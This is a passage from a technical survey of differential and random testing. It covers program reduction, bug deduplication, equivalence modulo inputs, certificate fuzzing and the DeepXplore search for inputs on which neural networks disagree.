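Regehr and colleagues compared C-Reduce with the line-based tool on 98 Csmith programs that triggered bugs in five compiler families. The table gives the medians.

| | 41 miscompilations | 57 crashes |
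|---|---|---|
| Original program | 55,727 bytes | 84,345 bytes |
| After line-based reduction | 6,559 bytes | 8,509 bytes |
| After C-Reduce | 192 bytes | 124 bytes |
| Time taken by C-Reduce | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

On average, C-Reduce's programs were more than 25 times smaller than those of the line-based tool. The median miscompilation test began as 94 kilobytes of Csmith output. Its reduced form copies one three-field structure into another, copies the second structure onto itself and prints the last field, so a compiler developer can see at a glance what should happen.

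### How reduction drifts into undefined behaviour

Csmith is designed to generate programs with only one meaning, but a reducer without similar safeguards can turn one into a program with several meanings in a single step. Suppose a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1, but returns something other than 3 when built with a faulty compiler. A reducer may try deleting the line that sets x. The variant then reads a variable that has no value, which is undefined behaviour, so it can return different numbers under two correct compilers. Regehr and colleagues report that this happened with GCC and Clang on a common Linux system, even without optimisation.

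If the interestingness test checks only that the outputs differ, it will accept this invalid variant. The reducer then goes on shrinking a program that no longer has to trigger the original bug and is not evidence of a bug in either compiler. Reducers always select shorter programs, so they tend to keep invalid variants, which are shorter than valid ones.

To prevent this, Regehr and colleagues passed each variant to KCC or Frama-C, tools that detect undefined behaviour as they work through a program. When they repeated the 41 miscompilation reductions with weaker checks instead (compiler warnings, a tool that analyses source code, and the memory checker Valgrind), 12 of the reduced programs contained undefined behaviour. They believed that a compiler team would start to ignore a tester after fewer than 12 invalid reports. Compiler teams had reason to be wary, since the makers of the Keil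 C compiler stated on their website that fewer than 1 per cent of the bug reports they received described real bugs.

The median reduction took 7 minutes with Frama-C as the checker and 72 minutes with KCC. Regehr and colleagues also compared the two tools' results on the same programs, in effect a differential test of the checkers. They found a few bugs in the tools and some cases where even experts could not say what the C standard requires.

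In *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, Regehr describes reducing a failing test from ordinary software, the arithmetic library GMP, which an old version of Clang had miscompiled. The test needed 128 source files. C-Reduce cut the 800 kilobytes of merged code to just under 4 when the interestingness test included a checker for undefined behaviour. Without the checker, it produced a 1-kilobyte program that was worthless as a bug report because it wrote outside the bounds of an array. In Regehr's experience, miscompilation reductions that ignore undefined behaviour nearly always end this way.

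Compiler crashes are easier to reduce, because developers will usually fix a crash even if the program that causes it reads an uninitialised variable. The interestingness test can therefore skip the slow checks for such errors, and the program need not be complete enough to run.

### When the reduced program shows a different bug

A reduced program can be valid and still trigger a different bug from the original, a problem Chen and colleagues call bug slippage. During a long reduction, the tool may try a variant that happens to trigger a second bug. If the interestingness test doesn't distinguish the two bugs, it accepts the variant, and the rest of the reduction follows the second bug.

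Chen and colleagues could measure slippage because they had worked out which bug each of their tests triggered. They found one clear case among 2,501 programs that crashed GCC 4.3.0, and 15 cases among 1,298 programs that it miscompiled. But for SpiderMonkey 1.6, an early version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, 23 per cent of the reduced programs triggered a different bug from the original. They suspect that slippage is more common in software with more bugs. GCC 4.3.0 was a mature compiler, while SpiderMonkey 1.6 had many faults in basic features of the language, so a program was more likely to trigger one of them as it was reduced.

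For crashes, the interestingness test can require the original error message, which prevents most slippage. A miscompilation produces no such message, so Regehr and colleagues suggest waiting until the developers have fixed the bug that the reduced program triggers, then running the original program again. If it still fails, it triggers another bug to report.

Some failures can't be reduced at all. If a crash depends on where the operating system places data in memory, the same variant may crash on one run and not on the next, so the reducer will discard useful variants. Other bugs appear only when a program is large enough to exhaust some limit inside the compiler.

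### Faster reducers and reducers that infer structure

Much of the work since C-Reduce aims to run fewer tests on variants that will not show the failure. One way is to assume monotonicity, meaning that if a program does not show the failure, no part of it will either. In the eight-line example, neither 1234 nor 5678 shows the failure, so 12, 34, 56 and 78 would not need to be tested. The assumption reduces the number of tests from 28 to eight.

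Real programs often violate this assumption. Suppose a program declares a variable on one line and uses it on another, and neither line is related to the bug. If the reducer deletes only the declaration, the program won't compile and the failure disappears, but if it deletes both lines, the failure returns. A reducer that relied on monotonicity would never try deleting both.

Tao and Xue treat monotonicity as a matter of degree. Their method scores how well the test results so far have fitted the monotonicity assumption and converts the score into a confidence level. When the assumption implies that a variant will not show the failure, the method skips the variant with a probability equal to that confidence. It took 59.2 per cent less processing time than CHISEL, a reducer that learns from earlier tests which deletions are likely to succeed, and its final programs were 6.7 per cent smaller.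 It took 22.0 per cent less time than ProbDD, which estimates a probability for each element, and its final programs were 3.0 per cent smaller.

C-Reduce's best transformations depend on detailed knowledge of C, which somebody has to write into the tool. *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) shows that a reducer can infer much of an input's structure from the failing input itself. Suppose a compiler crashes on any call to a function named `trace`. It still crashes if a space is added between the name and the parenthesis after it, but not if a space is added in the middle of the name. By inserting spaces throughout the input and checking whether the failure persists, AutoDiDact finds where words and symbols begin and end. It recognises brackets in a similar way. Adding a second pair of parentheses around an argument preserves the crash, while adding only one parenthesis does not, so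 the reducer learns to delete the two together.

Byte-level delta debugging reduced a 95-kilobyte C program that crashes GCC 4.3.0 to 45,061 bytes in 232,803 tests. AutoDiDact reduced it to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests, including those it needed to infer the structure. Kumbhakern and Gopinath tried AutoDiDact on 125 inputs in 18 families of formats. The tool found a usable separator in 75 inputs, including every text file, and its results on these were 83 per cent smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging. Binary files usually have no such separator, so the tool falls back on deleting bytes. AutoDiDact needed 54 per cent fewer tests than C-Reduce's mode for languages other than C. Its results were much smaller than C-Reduce's for XML but about 23 per cent larger for the other formats.

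These methods change only which variants a reducer tries. The interestingness test still has to reject the invalid ones.

### Duplicates that reduction removes, and those it leaves

In a small project, developers can avoid duplicates by fixing the first bug they see and running the tester again. Regehr, in *Fuzzers Need Taming*, calls this completely impractical for large projects, which may have hundreds or thousands of open bugs that nobody will fix soon. Testers of such projects need to know which failing programs are caused by the same bug before anyone fixes it.

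Reduction helps identify duplicates because C-Reduce replaces names, constants and types with standard ones wherever it can, so two long programs that look nothing alike can shrink to the same text. Chen and colleagues reduced all their failing programs and removed the exact copies.

| Failures | Failing programs | Left after reduction | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 4.3.0, crashes | 2,501 | 704 | 11 |
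| GCC 4.3.0, miscompilations | 1,298 | 1,275 | 35 |
| SpiderMonkey 1.6, all kinds | 2,603 | 1,749 | 28 |

Reduction eliminated 1,797 of the crash programs but only 23 of the miscompilation programs. Much of the difference probably comes from the requirements of the two interestingness tests. A program that crashes the compiler can shrink to a fragment because it never has to run, and every reduction of the same crash must preserve the same error message. A miscompilation test must remain a complete, valid program that prints a wrong result. Reduced miscompilation programs averaged 243 bytes, compared with 128 for crashes, which leaves more room for irrelevant differences. The crash set also had more programs per bug before reduction, about 227 compared with 37 for miscompilations.

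Error messages can sort many of the remaining crashes, though not perfectly. GCC's 11 crash bugs produced 11 different messages, but two bugs produced two messages each, and two messages were each shared by two bugs. In SpiderMonkey, the 28 bugs produced 300 different outputs, and only four bugs had an output that identified them.

### Ranking the failures by how different they are

Chen and colleagues framed deduplication as a ranking problem. Their tool, later known as Tamer, is designed to order a set of failing programs so that a developer sees as many different bugs as possible near the top. If the set contains N bugs, each of the first N programs in a perfect ranking would reveal a new one.

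The ranking needs a distance, a number that says how different two failures are. No single measure suits every bug, because one bug may depend on an unusual data type and another on the sheer number of variables. The group therefore tried many distances. Some were edit distances, which count how many characters a tool must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another, applied to the programs or to the compiler's error output. For others, the group described each failure by a list of counts, such as how often the program uses each symbol or how often the compiler runs each of its own functions while compiling it. The distance between two such lists u and v is the ordinary geometric one,

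d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₖ − vₖ)²).

The group gave less weight to counts that are high in nearly every test, since they reveal little about what went wrong.

After computing the distances, Tamer orders the failures by a method called furthest point first. It starts the list with an arbitrary failure, then repeatedly adds the one that is furthest from its nearest neighbour on the list. Suppose there are five failing programs, and Tamer compares them only by how often the compiler ran one particular function.

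| Program | Count | Actual bug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | First |
| B | 11 | First |
| C | 13 | First |
| D | 30 | Second |
| E | 60 | Third |

If the list starts with A, E comes second because it is the furthest away, at a distance of 50. D is 20 from A and 30 from E, so its nearest neighbour on the list is 20 away. B and C are only 1 and 3 from A, their nearest neighbour, so D comes third, followed by C and then B. The first three programs show all three bugs, whereas three programs drawn at random would do so only 30 per cent of the time.

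On the real data, a developer using the best ranking would have found all 11 crash bugs within the first 15 programs, compared with an average of 491 in random order, about 32 times as many. The speed-up was 2.6 times for the 35 miscompilation bugs and 4.6 times for the 28 SpiderMonkey bugs. Error messages plus program text worked best for the crashes and for SpiderMonkey. For miscompilations, which give no error message, the most useful clue was which functions the compiler had run.

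These figures come from the best of the many distance measures the group tried, chosen after they knew the answers, so a team with new failures might not do as well. The figures also measure how many programs a developer must examine to see every bug. For miscompilations, that was still 460, while Regehr expects a person to look at perhaps 10 or 15. In that range, the ranking showed roughly twice as many bugs as a random order. For SpiderMonkey, the first 15 programs contained 11 bugs instead of 5.

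Chen and colleagues found that sorting the failures into clusters and looking at one program from each was slower and less effective than furthest point first. For miscompilations, clustering missed at least 15 of the 35 bugs. They suspect that clustering methods work poorly for bugs that only one program triggers, while furthest point first ranks such outliers first.

The ranking also depended on good reduction. When Chen and colleagues ranked the original SpiderMonkey programs instead of the reduced ones, many distance measures did worse overall than a random order because irrelevant code obscured the relevant differences.

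### Grouping failures by the change that caused them

Researchers have since looked for better evidence of which miscompilations are duplicates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Compiler Bug De-duplication via Three-Dimensional Analysis*, introduced D3, which combines features of the failing program, the compiler optimisations needed to trigger the bug, and information about what the compiler does as it runs. In one step, D3 makes small changes to the failing program until it passes, so that the difference points to the cause. Zhou and colleagues object that this is almost impossible with a long program, so D3 needs reduced ones. It also relies on several other tools, some specific to one language.

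Zhou and colleagues instead use the compiler's history, in which developers record each change to the source code as a commit. If an old version handles a program correctly and a newer one does not, a binary search, called bisection, can find the first commit at which the program fails. The tester tries the version halfway between the two, keeps the half in which the failure begins, and repeats. This takes about ten steps for 1,000 commits. Developers have long used bisection to trace single bugs. Zhou and colleagues apply it to every failing program and measure the distance between two programs as the time between their first failing commits. They then rank the programs by furthest point first, as Tamer does.

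On the 1,235 programs for GCC 4.3.0, bisection alone found 24 of the 29 bugs within the first 64 programs, but it needed an average of 1,027 programs to find all 29.

Bisection can treat different bugs as duplicates when they trace back to the same commit. A large commit may introduce several mistakes, and a commit may also change a setting that exposes old mistakes in different parts of the compiler. Suppose programs P and Q run correctly before such a change and fail after it. Bisection gives the same commit for both, so their distance is zero, and once P is on the list, Q falls to the bottom even though it shows a different bug.

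BugLens, the finished method, separates such cases by also finding which optimisations each failure needs. P might fail only when the compiler removes repeated calculations, and Q only when it copies small functions into the places that call them. BugLens finds the necessary optimisations by running ddmin on a list of optimisations instead of the lines of a program. It then adds to the distance the proportion of settings in which the two failures differ. That proportion is never more than 1, while commits with different timestamps are at least one second apart, so the optimisations matter mainly when two programs lead to the same commit.

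The table shows how many of the 1,235 programs a developer would have to examine, on average, before seeing a given number of bugs.

| Method | 20 bugs | 28 bugs | All 29 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamer | 67 | 302 | 490 |
| D3 | 48 | 133 | 453 |
| BugLens | 43 | 128 | 176 |

Over five data sets, BugLens saved an average of 33.56 per cent of this effort compared with Tamer and 10.68 per cent compared with D3. On GCC 4.3.0, most of its lead over D3 comes from the last bug. Until then the two are close, and D3 is sometimes ahead. BugLens has a clearer advantage in convenience, because it also works on programs that nobody has reduced. It found 21 bugs in the first 100 of these, compared with 10 in random order. The search requires building many old versions of the compiler, but programs can share them, and Zhou and colleagues built 569 versions for the 1,235 programs.

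Bisection can also make one bug look like two. A program may start to fail only when a later commit makes an old fault reachable for it, so two programs with the same bug can lead to different commits. A developer then spends some time on a duplicate report, which is less serious than mistaking a new bug for a duplicate, because that bug may never be found.

Bisection needs an older compiler version that handles the program correctly, so it can't help with a bug that has been in the compiler from the start. Zhou and colleagues consider this a minor restriction for modern compilers, where most reported miscompilations are regressions. They propose that testers rank the unreduced programs first and reduce only the few they intend to report. After each round of fixes, testers can drop the programs that now pass, much as the Csmith group did. Ranking before reducing reverses the order Chen and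 colleagues recommended, and it avoids reducing hundreds of duplicates, each of which can take hours.

### Deciding what to report

Even after duplicates and invalid reports are removed, developers have limited time to fix the remaining bugs. In November 2012, Chen and colleagues counted 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity in GCC's database, and half of them were well over two years old. A random tester will keep rediscovering some of these old bugs. McKeeman concluded that developers should give high priority to bugs from random testing, because each one returns until somebody fixes it. But if ordinary programs rarely trigger such a bug, fixing it first mainly benefits the tester.

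Testers have usually filtered out known bugs with handwritten rules. A rule might turn off a language feature in the generator or discard every failure with a certain error message. While testing file systems for space missions at NASA, Groce and colleagues used rules such as ignoring any test in which a reset came within five operations of renaming a file. Such a rule is quick to write, but it also discards any new bug that matches it.

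Tamer offers a less drastic alternative. The user labels some failing programs as examples of known bugs, and the ranking treats them as if they were already at the top of the list. Programs that resemble these examples move towards the bottom, but stay on the list. Chen and colleagues tested this on SpiderMonkey by pretending that half of the bugs were known and supplying up to five examples of each. Developers would then have found the other bugs sooner than with a ranking that ignored the examples.

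None of these distances measures how serious a bug is. At Digital, crashes automatically got top priority, and the person running the tests went through the other results, discarded duplicates and uninteresting cases, and passed the rest to the development team. Miscompilations are harder to prioritise, because it is hard to tell from a 200-byte program which real programs the same fault might affect. Even the number of bugs depends partly on judgment, since developers may fix two related failures with one change or two. The tester can choose which program to send first, but the compiler's developers decide whether it shows a bug and when to fix it.

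## Comparison without a second compiler, and search guided by difference, 2014 to 2026

Csmith's programs expose a miscompilation when their output differs between two compilers, but a new language may have only one compiler. Its testers can still compare optimisation levels, though they will miss any fault that affects all levels alike. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, instead gave one compiler two different programs that should produce the same output.

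### Changing code that never runs

The method starts with a program and an input. This example reads a number n:

```c
int n, total = 10;
scanf("%d", &n);
if (n > 5)
    total = total * n;
printf("%d", total);
```

If the input is 3, the fourth line never runs and the program prints 10. A tester can replace that line with a bare semicolon, which does nothing, and the new program must still print 10 for the input 3. If the compiled program prints anything else, the compiler has a bug. For the input 8, the original prints 80 and the new program prints 10, but the tester never runs them on 8.

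Le and colleagues call two programs P and Q equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. If C(P) is the compiled form of P, then the compiler C has miscompiled at least one of the programs whenever

C(P)(i) ≠ C(Q)(i) for some i in I.

The compiler has no information about which input the tester will use, so it must produce code that is correct for every n. Removing the fourth line changes what the compiler can deduce about `total`, and therefore which optimisations it applies.

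Their tool, Orion, compiles the original program without optimisation, records its output and notes which lines ran. It then randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run, compiles the result at several optimisation levels and compares each output with the recorded one. It makes about eight variants of each program. If the original program has no undefined behaviour, neither do the variants, so Orion does not need Csmith's machinery for generating safe code. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code.

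One bug came from a small program in GCC's test suite that every compiler the group tried had compiled correctly. The program calls a function that makes ten checks and aborts if any of them fails. None fails, so Orion could delete the abort instructions, and in one variant it deleted five. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. There, one optimisation produced a four-byte read of a three-byte structure. Another treated that read as undefined because it went past the structure's end, and Clang left out instructions that should have filled the structure in. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

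Equivalence modulo inputs is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an existing test so that the new output is predictable. Regehr's *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* gives the example of a program that classifies triangles. An isosceles triangle remains isosceles when a tester moves, rotates or enlarges it, so one test yields many more. With compilers, the hard part is finding a change that makes the compiler process the code differently. Rewriting x as x + 0 preserves a program's meaning, but the optimiser immediately undoes it, so the rest of the compiler receives the same code as before.

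### How much Orion owed to Csmith

Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM in eleven months. Developers confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly.

All but four of the reports came from variants of Csmith programs. These programs take no input, so a line skipped in one run is skipped in every run, and each variant is always equivalent to its original. Regehr therefore considers the use of run-time information "a bit of a red herring" for these programs. The method still worked because compilers are imprecise at recognising code that can never run, and Csmith programs contain a lot of it. In Orion's tests they averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 never ran.

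Orion also produced many disagreements on real software, but Le and colleagues managed to reduce only one of those failures, a GCC crash, to a program they could report. Regehr adds that many real C programs contain undefined behaviour, which makes disagreements on them hard to trust.

Le and colleagues note that Orion found about as many GCC miscompilations in under a year as Csmith had found in several years. Regehr replies that this does not show that Orion is the better tool, because the Csmith group had deliberately reported one miscompilation at a time, and because GCC and LLVM had since become resistant to Csmith, which gives any new method an advantage. Nobody had yet run the two methods with the same amount of computation.

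Later tools made more kinds of changes. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (2015) describes a tool that both inserts and deletes code in the parts of a program that do not run. In *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, Sun, Le and Su also change code that does run. In *QEMI*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to software for programming quantum computers, where testers rarely have a reliable expected output.

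### Certificates made from parts of other certificates

Software for secure web connections had the opposite problem, with many implementations but few useful test inputs. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed document that links the site's name to its encryption key. A certificate authority signs the document, and a higher authority may vouch for that one, forming a chain. A library for TLS, the protocol formerly called SSL, checks the signatures, the dates and what each authority may sign. A random string is almost never a readable certificate, and ordinary certificates rarely test the unusual rules.

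In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and split them into parts. They randomly recombined these parts, along with some artificial ones, into 8,127,600 "frankencerts". Every frankencert can be read as a certificate, but many break the rules for a valid one. These invalid certificates are good tests because a TLS library must reject them, whereas Csmith has to avoid generating invalid programs.

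Brubaker and colleagues counted 62,022 frankencerts on which the libraries and browsers disagreed. They sorted these by combination of error codes into 208 patterns, which they traced to 15 causes by reading the source code. A few were false alarms, where the standard leaves the choice to the implementer. In one of the serious cases, the library MatrixSSL skipped a check on certificates in an old format, so anyone with a valid certificate of that kind could have issued a fake one for any website.

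In one case, a majority vote would have marked GnuTLS, the only correct library, as wrong. A certificate authority can forbid the authority below it from adding further intermediate authorities to the chain. The standard still allows the last certificate in such a chain to belong to an authority, but all the browsers and most of the libraries rejected chains that ended this way. GnuTLS accepted them because it followed the standard, and MatrixSSL accepted them because it ignored the restriction.

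### Keeping inputs that produce a new combination

The frankencert generator did not use the results of earlier tests, so its later certificates were no better targeted than its early ones. *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) used those results to guide the search. Many testing tools already did this with code coverage. They keep an input if it runs code that no earlier input has reached, then make small random changes to it to produce new inputs. NEZHA instead keeps an input if it produces a new combination of behaviours across all the programs being compared.

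Petsios and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs that check a file's version number. Program A first rejects odd numbers and then any number outside 1 to 7. Program B first rejects any number outside 3 to 7 and then odd numbers. The search starts with the versions 7, 0 and 1.

| Version | Program A | Program B | Runs new code? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rejects as odd | Rejects as odd | Yes | Yes |
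| 0 | Rejects as out of range | Rejects as out of range | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Rejects as odd | Rejects as out of range | No | Yes |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects as out of range | Yes | Yes |

A coverage-guided tool discards version 1, because each program has already run the code that rejects it. NEZHA keeps it, because the two programs have not given this pair of answers before. Adding 1 then gives version 2, which A accepts and B rejects. NEZHA can identify these combinations from the programs' outputs alone, so it also works on software whose code the tester cannot inspect.

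NEZHA found 778 discrepancies, 764 of them among six TLS libraries and the rest among programs that read PDF, archive and executable files. The total is the number of distinct combinations of error codes in which at least one program accepts the input and another rejects it, so one bug can be counted many times. Petsios and colleagues attribute the high figure for TLS partly to the libraries' detailed error codes. Two of the flaws NEZHA found allowed malicious files to get past the virus scanner ClamAV.

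By this measure, NEZHA found differences 52 times as fast as frankencerts. A later tool, described in *Coverage-Directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation*, returned to code coverage and found 71 differences in 10,000 rounds, 12 times as many as frankencerts and 1.4 times as many as NEZHA. By these ratios, NEZHA found between eight and nine times as many as frankencerts. Guidance clearly helps, but the case for using combinations instead of coverage is weaker than it appeared from NEZHA's own tests. Suman Jana, a co-author of the frankencert and NEZHA papers, also worked on DeepXplore (2017), which searches for inputs on which neural networks give different outputs.

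### What a million passing tests show

Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in LLVM. *CsmithEdge* recounts that in July 2019 Regehr "ran a million tests overnight without finding a crash or miscompile".

Suppose that a proportion p of the programs a generator writes would make the compiler fail. The probability that N independent programs all pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

For a million programs, this falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about three in a million. Regehr's run is therefore good evidence that LLVM failed on fewer than about three in a million of the programs Csmith was generating at the time. LLVM could still have had many bugs, because a run of this size has a 37 per cent chance of missing a bug that one program in a million triggers, and no run will find a bug that needs code Csmith never generates.

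In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) describe a new generator that exposed 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler over two years. They conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, not because the compiler has no bugs left.

Csmith puts its arithmetic inside safety checks, which can hide patterns that an optimiser looks for. YARPGen instead calculates the value of every variable as it writes the program. If an operation would overflow, YARPGen replaces it with a similar, safe one, such as +x for −x when x is the smallest possible integer. It also makes some stretches of code uniform, for example by using only bitwise operators, because many optimisations apply only where such operators occur together. As a trade-off, it left out function calls and had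 only experimental support for loops.

*CsmithEdge* cites a report that LLVM later became resistant to YARPGen too. YARPGen's makers, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, rebuilt it to test loop optimisations and found 122 more bugs in several compilers, as they report in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*. The CsmithEdge tool, which loosens Csmith's safety rules, found seven new miscompilations in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with the original Csmith had missed.

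### Language models as testers

Language models can write test programs without a separate generator for each language. Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026), in *FUNFUZZ*, used one to find 119 bugs in GCC and Clang, of which developers confirmed 80. *Discovering 100+ Compiler Defects in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that another tool found 106 bugs in the same compilers in three days, 76 of them confirmed.

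FunFuzz looks only for crashes and internal errors, which it can detect without comparison. Programs written by language models are harder to use for finding miscompilations because they lack Csmith's safeguards against undefined behaviour. Language models are also slow. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2025) found that Csmith on an ordinary processor wrote nearly a hundred times as many programs as models running on a data-centre graphics chip, and some of the models' programs did not compile.

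A language model can also write the generator, which then runs at full speed. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes doing this for ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source compiler for graphics chips. In three days the generator found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, though some probably share a cause. Testers outside NVIDIA cannot fix ptxas, so each time the generator found a bug, the model changed the generator to avoid it.

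Lebar then had language model agents read LLVM's source code and look for mistakes. They reported a bug in its code for AMD graphics chips every four minutes, when the generator was taking hours to find a new one. They also found a serious error in how LLVM stores data shared by several threads, which random testing would have struggled to reach. But the agents were sometimes wrong about what counts as a bug, whereas each failure from the generator came with a program that demonstrably gave the wrong result. The agents' finds were also less severe on average.

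### GCC as the reference for an AI-written compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

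Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. This narrows the search much like bisection, but over files instead of commits. Agents working on different sets of files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

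Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both, and finding these pairs required delta debugging. The script checked only whether the whole kernel worked, so it could miss an error in code that the kernel did not run during the check. It did not compare the two compilers' machine code, which can differ even when both are correct.

The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites, yet it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) reduced failing YARPGen programs and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler bugs they exposed, with GCC and LLVM as references. Many of the bugs were basic errors in converting between number types. For instance, in some constant expressions the compiler could treat the unsigned value `-8u` as −8 instead of 4,294,967,288.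 Codex went badly wrong once, when a poorly reduced program contained undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that attempt.

After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each generator found no miscompilation. By the calculation above, the repaired compiler probably miscompiles fewer than about 15 in a million programs from either generator. Regehr still has no doubt that it contains more basic bugs, in parts of C that neither generator covers.

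## Searching for inputs on which models disagree, 2017 to 2026

NEZHA and similar testers change an input at random and keep the results that look promising. A neural network allows a more direct search because its output usually changes smoothly with its input. A tester can calculate the gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each pixel of an image would raise or lower the network's score. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but a tester can keep the weights fixed and adjust the image instead.

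*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to find inputs on which several networks disagree. Most of the networks were classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "car" and "face". Developers normally test classifiers on hand-labelled images, but labelling is expensive and the images seldom include rare situations. DeepXplore needs no labels, because it compares networks built for the same task. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image.

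### How DeepXplore changes an image

DeepXplore starts from a seed, an input that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs. If Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c for the input x, DeepXplore searches for an x that increases

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

The sum is large when the other networks remain confident in c. Subtracting λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] favours images that make network j less confident in c. The function fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, and including it steers the search towards unused parts of the networks. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal.

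Pei and colleagues measure progress on the last goal by neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. For a set of tests T, a network with neurons N, and a threshold t,

coverage(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for the input x.

For each seed, the search repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to the image.
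2. Alter the gradient so that the change will obey the chosen constraints.
3. Multiply the result by a step size and add it to the image.
4. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the image and move to the next seed.

The constraints are meant to keep the inputs realistic. Under the lighting constraint, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. A second constraint confines all changes to one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the camera. A third adds small dark patches that resemble dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the file that declares an app's components and permissions but may not delete any, so the app keeps working.

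A two-pixel image is enough to show one step. Let each brightness lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that classifiers A and B answer "car" for a positive score and "face" for a negative one:

A(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1
B(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.1

To change only B's answer, a tester increases A(x) − B(x). This is the objective with λ₁ = 1, using scores instead of probabilities and omitting the coverage term because these classifiers have no hidden neurons. The gradient is (3 − 1, 1 − 4) = (2, −3), so the tester brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. With a step size of 0.1, the pixels change by 0.2 and −0.3. Under the lighting constraint, both pixels must change equally. The gradient's average is negative, so both darken by 0.1.

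| Image | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0, car | 0.4, car |
| After an unconstrained step (0.7, 0.2) | 1.3, car | −0.6, face |
| After a lighting step (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6, car | −0.1, face |

Either step produces a disagreement. In a real network the gradient changes after every step, so the search may take hundreds of them.

### Fifteen networks and some near-copies

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five data sets: handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs from ImageNet, road images for self-driving cars, PDF files and Android apps. The networks for PDFs and apps detect malware. With 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 difference-inducing inputs for each network. On a laptop, it took less than a second per input on average.

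Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly such networks are tested, since ten random inputs ran every line of their Python code. At an activation threshold of 0.75, the same inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of the neurons. DeepXplore's tests covered on average 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2 per cent more than adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool one network.

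The group also used the tests for training. They added 100 difference-inducing images to the 60,000 training images of three models that classify digits, labelled each new image with the majority answer, and trained for five more rounds. The average gain in accuracy was 1 to 3 per cent larger than with the same number of random or adversarial images.

One experiment comes close to comparing a model with its next version. The group trained variants of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, each differing from the original in only one respect, and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find the first input on which the original and a variant disagreed.

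| Difference from the original | Average steps |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | None found in 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |
| 5 rounds of training | 454 |
| 40 rounds of training | 210 |

The search took longer when the networks were more alike. In the case with one training image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps, but those two networks may still disagree on some inputs.

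### Images with no right answer

When two C compilers disagree on a valid program with only one meaning, at least one is wrong, because the C standard determines the answer. An image classifier has no such standard. Its specification is roughly "what a person would see", and the training examples give the answer only for particular images. An altered image may have no right answer. If the open top of a handwritten 4 gradually closes, the digit becomes a 9, and people will disagree about some of the images in between. Networks are also likely to disagree about those images, so a search for disagreement tends to lead to them.

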